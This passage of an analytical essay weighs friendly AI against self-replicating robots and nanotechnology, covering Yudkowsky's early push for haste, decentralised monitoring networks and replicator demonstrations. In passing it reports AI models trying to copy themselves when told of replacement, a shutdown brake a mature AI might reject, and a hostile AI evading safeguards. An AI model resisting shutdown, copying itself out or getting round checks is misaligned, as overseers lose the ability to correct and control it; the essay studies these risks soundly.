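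Marlow answered within the hour. He supported nanotechnology even though he considered it the biggest risk he could see, but he opposed building an AI smarter than people. He was amazed that Yudkowsky wanted to put such an AI in charge of nanotechnology, because that would give it the quickest way to get rid of everyone.

He worried that the armed forces would tamper with the AI or seize it at the critical moment. Yudkowsky's formula includes this risk in the probability that the first group makes its AI friendly, but he said little about it. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he expected the most advanced projects to have the best researchers, who were the most likely to get friendliness right, but their skill would not help much if soldiers took over the laboratory.

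Marlow also thought the AI might malfunction and be impossible to switch off. Yudkowsky had considered this, and *Creating Friendly AI* includes a brake for an AI that rewrites itself. If such an AI normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it would have to stop improving itself after 50,000 that no programmer had reviewed. If it reached 51,000, it would save its work and shut down. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift safeguard, because a more advanced AI would notice the brake and have to agree with it. The brake might therefore prevent an accident during development, but it wouldn't restrain a mature AI that ran every factory.

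Marlow worried most that an AI might be completely alien. It might help people create a utopia or exterminate them tomorrow, for reasons they couldn't guess. Yudkowsky thought people were wrongly imagining an AI as a human in a machine. Humans want power because their ancestors evolved to win power struggles, and an AI has no such ancestry. In his view, an AI's trustworthiness wouldn't depend on how much power it held.

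Marlow replied that he had never said otherwise, and that more power meant more danger. His argument was the stronger one, because an AI with a 1% chance of going wrong may be equally unreliable running a lawnmower or the world's factories, but its failure would be a catastrophe only if it ran the factories. Yudkowsky's point about ancestry is also weaker now, because AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may pick up human habits from it.

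A guardian would also need an extremely low failure rate, in strange situations as well as ordinary ones. If it made one decision a day about each of a million workshops and exceeded its authority once in 10,000 decisions, it would do so 100 times a day. Good behaviour in routine tests wouldn't show that it was reliable enough, since researchers have provoked AI models into trying to copy themselves by telling them they were about to be replaced.

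It would also be hard to check a guardian AI before giving it power, whereas people can test a security chip by trying to break it. Yudkowsky pointed out that an inspector can fairly easily confirm that a replicator encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but he didn't believe anyone could write a law that guaranteed a friendly AI and that a court could enforce objectively. He meant this as an argument against regulating AI, but it also counts against relying on AI to control replicators.

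### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In March 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to create a superhuman AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He preferred to gamble on the AI because he thought it might be benevolent, whereas "ravenous goo" was certain to eat people. In another message, written when he was 19, he said he couldn't ask for more time because Zyvex wouldn't wait. He thought keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things.

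Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described how he came to reject this. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done. He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought that would be too prideful. He also refused to use not having a program ready to run as an excuse, since he had fully intended to build one and had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed.

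By 2001 he took the problem of friendliness seriously, but he did not really believe that he could fail. He now thought that developers who feared losing a race were making the same mistake. They could easily imagine a rival finishing first, but not their own error killing everyone. Being the best project available was no protection, because the best project could still be unsafe. He concluded that he should not have gone ahead until he knew it was safe.

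This is a change in q. If his early designs had almost no chance of producing a friendly AI, then q was close to zero and S was close to (1 − a)·d. Finishing sooner would have raised a and so reduced the chance of survival, unless d was also zero. His new rule of waiting for safety is stricter than the formula, under which a gamble would still be worth taking if everyone were otherwise certain to die.

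Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who tried to solve friendliness before building an AI would probably lose the race. He also thought people might miss important things if they studied friendliness without a concrete AI design. Another commenter answered that building AI faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both have a point. A developer who takes the time to solve friendliness may finish too late to prevent anything, but skipping that work to win the race would create the danger everyone was trying to avoid.

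Yudkowsky has since become one of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of more powerful AI.

### The failed dates and the satire

There was no nanotechnology war by 2015. The deadlines for AI also passed. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he thought AI probably had to arrive by then to come before more destructive technologies. In 2000 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

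The formula contains no dates, so wrong dates don't refute it, but they do undermine the reason for hurrying. Haste can raise a by much only if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Suppose nanoscale replicators are so distant that a is already 0.9. If haste raises a to 0.95 but lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3, S falls from 0.36 to 0.285, even if nobody would survive replicators that came first.

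People on the list had doubted the forecasts from the start. One member, Lyle Burkhead, told Yudkowsky and den Otter that they were at least as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky replied that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, so there was no reason to rule out 10%, 70% or 95%. The case for haste needs a high probability, but this argument shows only that one is possible and gives no reason to choose 70% over 1%.

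A recent satire pushes the argument further. If the future could contain 10⁵² lives, then even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 per life saved, the world should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build friendly AI before the nanobots arrive, which the satirist offers to do for $1 million a year.

The joke applies to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives, not to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 70%. The same arithmetic doesn't particularly support haste, since a 10⁻⁴⁰ increase in the chance that a rushed AI kills everyone would also mean a trillion expected deaths. One reader of the satire added that people tend to trust informal arguments as much as the mathematics in them. The warning also applies to the survival formula, because its algebra is sound but nobody knows the values of a, q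 and d.

### Many watchers instead of one

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, offers the most developed alternative to a single guardian. They say an AI that takes over the world would at best be a "Benevolent Dictator". They think political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

A network of automatic monitors would watch for dangerous nanotechnology and disclose information to people only when it met criteria that everyone had agreed on in advance. A precedent is Thinthread, an American intelligence programme that encrypted data about individuals and revealed it only if a judge found probable cause. The government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001.

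The monitors would also watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctioned. Their designs would be public, and all the countries involved would switch on their parts of the system at the same time. Such an active shield would not require anyone to trust one government or one machine.

Peterson and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. In their view, new AIs should join it as many separate agents serving different people. They argue that engineers who know enough to give the first powerful AI the right goals also know enough to stop it from taking over. Preventing a takeover would avoid having to settle what humanity really wants, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years.

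That last advantage is large. Instructing an AI not to exceed its authority may be difficult, but it is surely easier than defining the good of humanity and building an AI that pursues it.

The weak points are timing and security. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap in AI is more likely than a gradual one, and it would leave the least time to distribute AIs. They also admit they have no simple answer to the problem of a country that finishes its part of the shield early and attacks before the others are ready. Even a country that doesn't want war might attack because it fears that a rival will.

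The whole plan depends on secure computers. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations. One of the best exceptions is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood expert attackers. The proof holds only if the hardware behaves as its designers describe.

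Watchers also have to be independent. If five such watchers each have a 10% chance of ignoring a violation, all five will ignore it only once in 100,000 times. If they all run copies of the same AI, they may share the same flaw, and the chance that all five ignore the violation could be close to 10%. But the more varied the AIs are, the more likely it is that one of them is an aggressor, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a pack of cards. A decentralised system needs AIs that are different enough to catch one another's mistakes and well enough matched that none can overpower the rest.

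### Whether narrower tools would be enough

Much of the work of controlling replicators doesn't require an AI that has its own values or authority over people. In a passage that Michael Butler quoted during the 2001 exchange, Drexler already expected AI systems to strengthen an active shield.

A simple program with good records can find a buyer whose orders for motor controllers double every five weeks. Image recognition software can check satellite images for new workshops. Designing a defence is harder, but an AI that controls no machinery can still propose designs for engineers to test. Peterson and colleagues expect that people will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it, which would let work on defences start early.

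More general AI would help with false alarms. If a search flags 8 million innocent people and each case takes an officer a day, clearing them all would keep about 36,000 officers busy for a year. An AI that could read the records and ask sensible questions might clear most of these people much sooner, and humans could still make every decision to arrest.

Acting without human approval is the riskiest step, and how fast the AI must respond depends on the replicator. Against macroscopic machines, an AI can raise the alarm and leave the decision to people. Nanoscale replicators that double in minutes would require an automatic response, but it could follow fixed rules, as an immune system does. Its builders could limit the area it covers and the number of machines it may destroy before a person has to approve more. These limits would sometimes let an outbreak grow, but they would prevent a faulty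 shield from doing even more harm.

No set of narrow tools can make a government stop building replicators in secret. A friendly AI could do so only if it were stronger than that government, and a government able to turn away inspectors would have good reason to prevent such an AI from being built or to build its own first. With macroscopic replicators, rivals would have months or years to negotiate inspections instead. Yudkowsky's case is strongest for nanoscale weapons that could multiply within a day, because diplomacy would be too slow and whichever government owned the narrow tools would control how they were used.

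## Whether self-replicating robots are easier to build than general AI

A plan that relies on friendly AI to manage replicators can work only if the AI exists before they start to spread. Engineers might be able to build replicators first, perhaps decades earlier, because a crude replicator might need very little intelligence, while an AI that could police every workshop would need a great deal.

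General AI here means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A friendly AI fit to guard the world would have to be at least that capable and reliably benevolent, so it can't arrive before general AI and might arrive much later. The objection is serious if self-replicating robots are easier to build than general AI, but much less serious if the robots need general AI to run them.

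### Why the robots might be easier

Bacteria have no general intelligence, yet they copy themselves using materials they find around them. In *For FAI*, an online discussion about AI and nanotechnology, one participant estimates that the bacterium *E. coli* has about 25,000 moving parts. Insects reproduce with very small brains, and aphids can produce daughters without mating.

These examples show that a replicator can run without general intelligence. They show less about how hard one is to design, because evolution took billions of years to produce bacteria. But human engineers could do all the thinking in advance, so the machine would only have to follow a routine.

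An artificial replicator could also take two shortcuts that bacteria can't. Its owner can buy the parts it can't make and arrange its surroundings so that very little goes wrong. Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use both. They look like large inchworms and join premade pieces into structures or into more robots. The robots have no AI, and according to Science News Explores, no person directs the copying. A computer program works out how many robots a job needs, then assigns each one to work on the structure, copy itself or build a bigger robot.

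*Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a robot arm that could assemble a second arm from parts ordered online, with no human help. Cheap hobby motors would move the arm, webcams would guide it, and shaped blocks would hold two parts in place while it drove in a screw. The author, a mechanical engineer, said that robot arms sell for about twice the cost of their components, so arms that assembled their own copies could be sold for less. Hobbyists would then add designs for other machines, and he expected competition to spread the method until it had automated the whole economy.

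Such an arm would do all of the assembly itself but make none of the parts. One reader asked why a robot that ordered another finished robot wouldn't also count as self-replicating. The novelist Samuel Butler had defended a broad view of reproduction in 1872, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. He argued that red clover needs bees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. For safety, though, it matters a great deal what outside help a robot needs, because an arm that depends on factories and couriers stops multiplying when they stop delivering.

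Another reader objected that the arm wouldn't be cheap. Factories with specialised equipment make robots for less, just as they make plastic goods for less than a 3D printer can. The engineer partly agreed. He thought self-copying arms might still win where buyers want only a few of each design, and he listed four other situations that would favour self-replication:

- Demand rises and falls suddenly, and ordinary factories are expensive to expand or shrink.
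- Shipping new equipment is very expensive or impossible, as on Mars.
- Local raw materials could support exponential growth.
- The machines often suffer damage and need constant repair.

The reply about cost explains why companies might not bother to build the arm, but it doesn't show that the arm is hard to build. A government that wanted a secret supply of robots might pay extra. The engineer's own estimate is better evidence of difficulty. He was confident that existing technology was good enough, but he expected the mechanical work to take him months, and he expected to need years of study before he could make a reasonable attempt at the software.

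### Why they might be harder

A self-replicating robot that buys parts leaves most of the work to other factories, but one without suppliers would have to do that work itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* states that a self-replicating factory with complete closure must make all of its components and all the tools that make them. For example, a lathe needs bearings, making the bearings takes a grinder, and the grinder needs wheels and a motor. Chips are the hardest components to make, since a plant for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars and buys its equipment from specialists around the world.

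Such a factory is hard to design as well as to supply. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)*, which discusses physicist Richard Feynman's proposal to build ever smaller machines, points out that an engineer normally knows what a factory has to make before designing it, but here the factory has to make itself. Every tool the designer adds is another thing the factory must make, which may require yet another tool, so the designer has to keep revising until no new tools are needed. Most published designs avoid this problem by starting from complicated ready-made parts, while others start from natural materials and become too complex to build.

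Unplanned faults are a third difficulty, and they get worse as closure rises, because making a part takes many more steps than unpacking one. If a copy takes 10,000 operations, and each has one chance in 10,000 of failing in a way the robot can't correct, the robot finishes 37% of the copies it starts. In seven attempts, the number of copies Feynman expected from an Autofac, it makes 2.6 working copies on average, so the population grows. If a copy instead takes 100,000 operations, only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds and the population dies out.

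Engineers can make each operation more reliable, but a robot that notices a dropped screw and picks it up does better still. It also has to recognise that a cutter is wearing down before later parts come out the wrong size. Fixed routines can handle the faults their programmer thought of, but the philosopher Ryan Jenkins told Science News Explores that the real world will always produce situations nobody prepared a robot for. He was talking about ethics, but the same is true of machine shops. Tesla had this problem on an assembly line full of robots. In April 2018, after delays in producing the Model 3, its chief executive Elon Musk said that humans were underrated and that the company's excessive automation was his own mistake.

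One reader of the LessWrong proposal thought that anyone who improved the arm would end up recreating the industry we already have, which grows by a few percent a year. Separate robots for mining, refining and power generation would work better than one robot that did everything. Some would have to be very large, and others would only carry things between sites. People would take over the jobs they did better than robots.

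That comparison is useful because industry as a whole is the only system of its kind with nearly complete closure, and it still runs on human labour. Its slow growth is weaker evidence than it may seem, though, because much of its output goes to consumers rather than into more factories, as Binder's figures show.

### What the demonstrations copied

Researchers have been building small replicators since 1957, when the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, cut two kinds of block, A and B, from plywood. According to Freitas and Merkle, loose blocks on a track never joined when someone shook them. If the track already held a pair hooked together in the order AB, collisions made other blocks join as AB, and a BA pair likewise produced more BA pairs. Lionel Penrose later designed columns of five blocks that could move about on a flat surface. Two linked columns collected two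 more, and the group of four split into two pairs.

The most ambitious plan was for a self-replicating lunar factory, but nobody built any part of it. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) records the ten-week summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California where participants designed the factory in 1980. Later writers took it as their model. Freitas (1981) described how it would grow from a 100-ton "seed" and estimated how much of its own material it could supply.

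The RepRap printer exists, but it only partly replicates itself. The Foresight Institute called it about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, because it makes about half its parts and making parts is about half the problem. The other half is assembly, which the LessWrong engineer estimated took a person more than nine hours of careful work.

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in *Nature*, describes robots that reproduced only by assembling cubes into copies of themselves. The team, working in Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University, built cubes about ten centimetres wide that could swivel along a diagonal and hold one another with electromagnets. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) describes how a stack of four bent over, put its top cube on the table and added more cubes to it. The stack couldn't reach over a copy of its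 own height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*.

Xenobots are made of living cells from the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put 12 xenobots, each a ball of about 3,000 cells, into a dish with some 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles, and the larger piles became swimming balls within five days. No new balls formed in dishes that held only loose cells.

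Four of the five trials produced one generation of offspring, and the fifth produced two. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters designs and keeps the best, then produced a design for a C-shaped parent. Parents of this shape produced up to four generations, but their offspring were ordinary balls that didn't inherit the improvement.

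Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has since built two more systems. One, described in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in July 2025), used magnetic bars that lengthen and shorten. Six bars crawled together into a flat shape and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and then moved over 66.5% faster down a slope. Other bars replaced a dead one and helped a flat group fold. This was growth and repair more than copying, but no outside machine lifted or joined anything.

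*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated copying in robots made of three and five identical modules. Each robot collected as many spare modules as it contained, folded them into a second robot and separated from it. Each of the two body shapes succeeded once. Nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can copy themselves.

The table compares what these machines needed from people or their surroundings.

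| Machine | What people supplied | What guided the copying or growth |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks, 1957 | Ready-cut blocks and shaking | Chance collisions and the shape of the blocks |
| RepRap | Motors, chips, rods and assembly | A person |
| Cornell's cubes, 2005 | Cubes with motors and computers at fixed "feeding stations", and power through the table | A stored program |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Live frog cells, with a fresh dish for each generation | The movement of the cells |
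| MIT's inchworms | Premade pieces | A program |
| Columbia's bars, 2025 | Bars with motors and batteries, plus a ledge and an obstacle to fold against | A person at a keyboard, with some preset movements |
| Columbia's modules, October 2026 | Modules with motors, batteries and computers | A person who chose every step and turn, then a preset separation |

Closure has hardly improved in almost 70 years. Penrose started with pieces of plywood, while each Columbia module is already a small robot. Engineers have become much better at making parts that join together, but of these machines, only the RepRap makes any parts.

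The two groups of Lipson's machines suggest that a fixed routine can replace judgement only where people have already arranged the setting so that none is needed. At Cornell the spare cubes were always in the same places, so a stored program was enough. At Columbia the modules lay scattered about, and a human operator had to watch the robot, steer it to each one, and judge by eye whether the magnets had connected.

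*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* reports Lipson's view that self-replication is a matter of degree. He and his student Bryant Adams pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. By that standard, robots that assemble finished modules on a laboratory table are self-replicating, and they are much easier to build than general AI. Several groups have already built them. A free-living robot that makes its own motors would be harder to build, and may not be easier than general AI.

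### Factories that build robots

Companies have had robots building robots for over 20 years. The magazine *Business 2.0* reported in 2003 that a Japanese factory owned by Fanuc, a maker of industrial robots, made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. People had prepared the factory carefully, and they delivered the supplies and repaired the machines. The robots could not have built the factory itself.

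Makers of humanoid robots now promise something closer to self-replication, because a humanoid might move from one job to another as a person does. In February 2025 the American company Apptronik announced that the manufacturer Jabil would produce its Apollo robot and put new ones to work in Jabil's own factories, sorting, fetching parts and doing some light assembly. Both companies looked forward to the robots helping to build more Apollos. The next month another American company, Figure, announced a factory that could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its robots would help on the production line.

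These are plans, and reporters have found that such companies can exaggerate the scale of early trials. Figure's chief executive had described a fleet of its robots working at a BMW plant in South Carolina. BMW told *Fortune* in spring 2025 that only one robot was operating at a time, and its only job was loading metal parts for other machines to weld. Figure later said that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts there over several months, and that the forearm had been the component most likely to fail.

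Loading 90,000 parts is useful work and a much harder test than a demonstration video. But it is only one of the thousands of tasks needed to build a humanoid, and people in the building handle everything unexpected. If a robot's forearm keeps failing, someone also has to make replacements. Academic research in late 2026 is no more advanced. According to Zhang and colleagues, physical reproduction by purely electromechanical machines has largely been limited to simulations or structured, partly prepared environments.

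### How near general AI is

AI software has improved much faster on the same kind of task. In nine months, the best models that Air and colleagues tested went from rarely copying an AI onto another computer to usually succeeding. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still steering a robot by hand towards three modules on the floor.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the test computers were easy targets and a small university group doesn't have an AI company's budget. It still suggests that machines are acquiring judgement about software sooner than the ability to handle objects. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the same pattern in the 1980s, when computers could do well in intelligence tests but couldn't match the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

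People disagree about how soon all this will add up to general AI. Binder thinks it is still not close. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Their combined estimate was 2047 for an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for an even chance that every *occupation* could be fully automated. An occupation is only a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that their dates deserve little trust. The researchers also answered before the advances that Air and colleagues measured.

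Both questions included physical work. An AI that could do every job in a mine, a foundry and a chip plant could by definition run a replicating factory, so self-replicating robots can't come much later than general AI in this sense. General AI limited to intellectual work could arrive before robots can reliably handle screws.

Nanoscale replicators seem further away than either. *For FAI*, written by someone who had worked in materials science, considers them less likely than human-level AI and compares building with atoms to making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. A bioengineer in the same discussion instead expected self-assembling nanotechnology "long before strong AI", because cells already do something similar and engineers could combine tested biological modules without understanding every detail.

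A biologist replied that such machines would resemble living things, make frequent errors, need nutrients or outside equipment, and never be able to live on rock. Another participant quoted a physics professor as saying that we already have grey goo and "It's called bacteria." He reasoned that if bacteria haven't consumed the planet, nanoscale machines of similar ability won't either. Others answered that a jet outperforms any bird, so evolution hasn't necessarily reached the limit of what is possible.

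AI has since advanced rapidly, while Freitas and Merkle's work on building with diamond has not, so the case that AI will arrive before diamond-like replicators now looks stronger. The bioengineer's view is more plausible for replicators made from living material. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous without any intelligence, and by Glickstein's estimate of 10 to 30 years, they could arrive before general AI.

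### Whether both might arrive together

For robots of ordinary size, the most important missing part may be the AI that runs them. Feynman's Autofac and Forethought's industrial explosion both depend on such an AI. Similarly, NASA's 1980 study *Advanced automation for space missions* lists the lunar factory among four projects for which it had to assess AI and machine technologies that did not yet exist.

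Freitas and Merkle describe three alternatives that the planners considered in case the AI fell short. Workers on Earth could control the machines directly, they could supervise a computer that did the routine work, or people could live in the factory. Any of these could get the factory working sooner. But a factory that needs people can grow only as fast as its owner can recruit them. If one operator could look after ten machines, a billion machines would need 100 million operators, which would strongly limit runaway growth.

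Better AI would remove that limit. Self-replicating robots might then appear within a few years of that AI, or even shortly before general AI, since running a machine shop doesn't require the ability to write novels or prove theorems. An AI with good eyesight, a sense of touch and a machinist's experience could be enough. Whether the robots arrive first probably depends on how much general intelligence a machinist's experience involves, which nobody knows.

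This possibility weakens the original objection without removing it. If the robots need something close to general AI, they are unlikely to arrive decades before it, while people are still waiting for it. But an AI can run a workshop without being friendly, as long as it obeys its owner, who may be the person misusing it.

### Turchin's condition

Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to humanity's survival, considered a similar question of timing for armed drones in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* He started with the cost of one drone for each of 10 billion people, which would be $300 billion at $30 per drone. If each drone cost $10, the total would be $100 billion, about the most he thought a superpower would spend on such a weapon.

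He then turned each common objection into a condition that would have to hold before drones could threaten the whole world. The drones would have to be very cheap, travel more than 1,000 kilometres and get past defences, and somebody would need a reason to build huge numbers of them, such as a world war. Superintelligence would also have to arrive at least several years after engineers had shrunk the AI of a self-driving car to fit inside a drone. If it came sooner, nobody would have had time to build the swarms, and the superintelligence would be the greater concern.

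Turchin put the chance that drone swarms alone would cause extinction at about 1%, although he thought they could more easily contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. He also argued that an army of drones needs only a simple program to find and kill people, so this catastrophe could happen before superintelligence and even prevent anyone from creating it.

His drones come from ordinary factories, and he mentions self-copying ones only in a list of possible types. The condition applies to replicators too, but they need enough doublings rather than several years of production, so the length of delay that matters depends on their doubling time. Suppose the first replicator starts working two years before a superintelligence arrives. With a doubling time of one year, one machine becomes four. With Feynman's five weeks, it becomes nearly two million. A nanoscale replicator that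 doubled every day would run out of materials within months. A short delay in AI is therefore potentially disastrous if the machines double quickly. Slow doubling would make it harmless, except that a country starting with thousands of automated factories could still gain a large military advantage.

### What each order means for the response

If macroscopic replicators come first, people will have to control them without a friendly AI for a while, but they will probably have time to do so. The early machines would depend on bought parts and double slowly, so supplier checks, inspections and a ban on free-living designs could keep their numbers small. A friendly AI that arrived ten years later might have to deal with a few thousand machines instead of a billion. In this case, the plan to wait for AI fails only if people use it as a reason to postpone other controls.

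If nanoscale replicators or dangerous artificial microbes come before general AI, however, a friendly AI that arrives ten years later would be too late to stop something that spreads in a month. We would have to either prevent the first one from being made, as the scientists who warned against mirror life want to do, or have defences ready beforehand. Research on friendly AI would help with neither, though existing AI could help to design the defences.

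If general AI comes first, whether it is friendly or hostile matters more than any rule about robots. A friendly AI could design a shield against replicators, check workshops and perhaps persuade rival governments to accept inspections. A hostile one could design the replicators itself and could use any automated factory. Security chips and limits on what robots may build would protect people against an AI as well as against thieves, but engineers designed them to stop human attackers, and a much more capable AI might get round them.

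If self-replicating robots and general AI arrive together, the AI becomes a vitamin part, one the robots need but can't make. A workshop that can't copy itself without a model in a company's data centre stops when the company withdraws the model, much as a broadcast replicator stops without its signal. Governments could require AI companies to refuse to run unlicensed copying, and there are far fewer such companies than workshops. This control works only while suitable models need a data centre or remain secret. Anthropic's test on television boxes suggests that the size of models won't preserve it for long, and once anyone can download an AI that can run a machine shop, no company can withdraw it.
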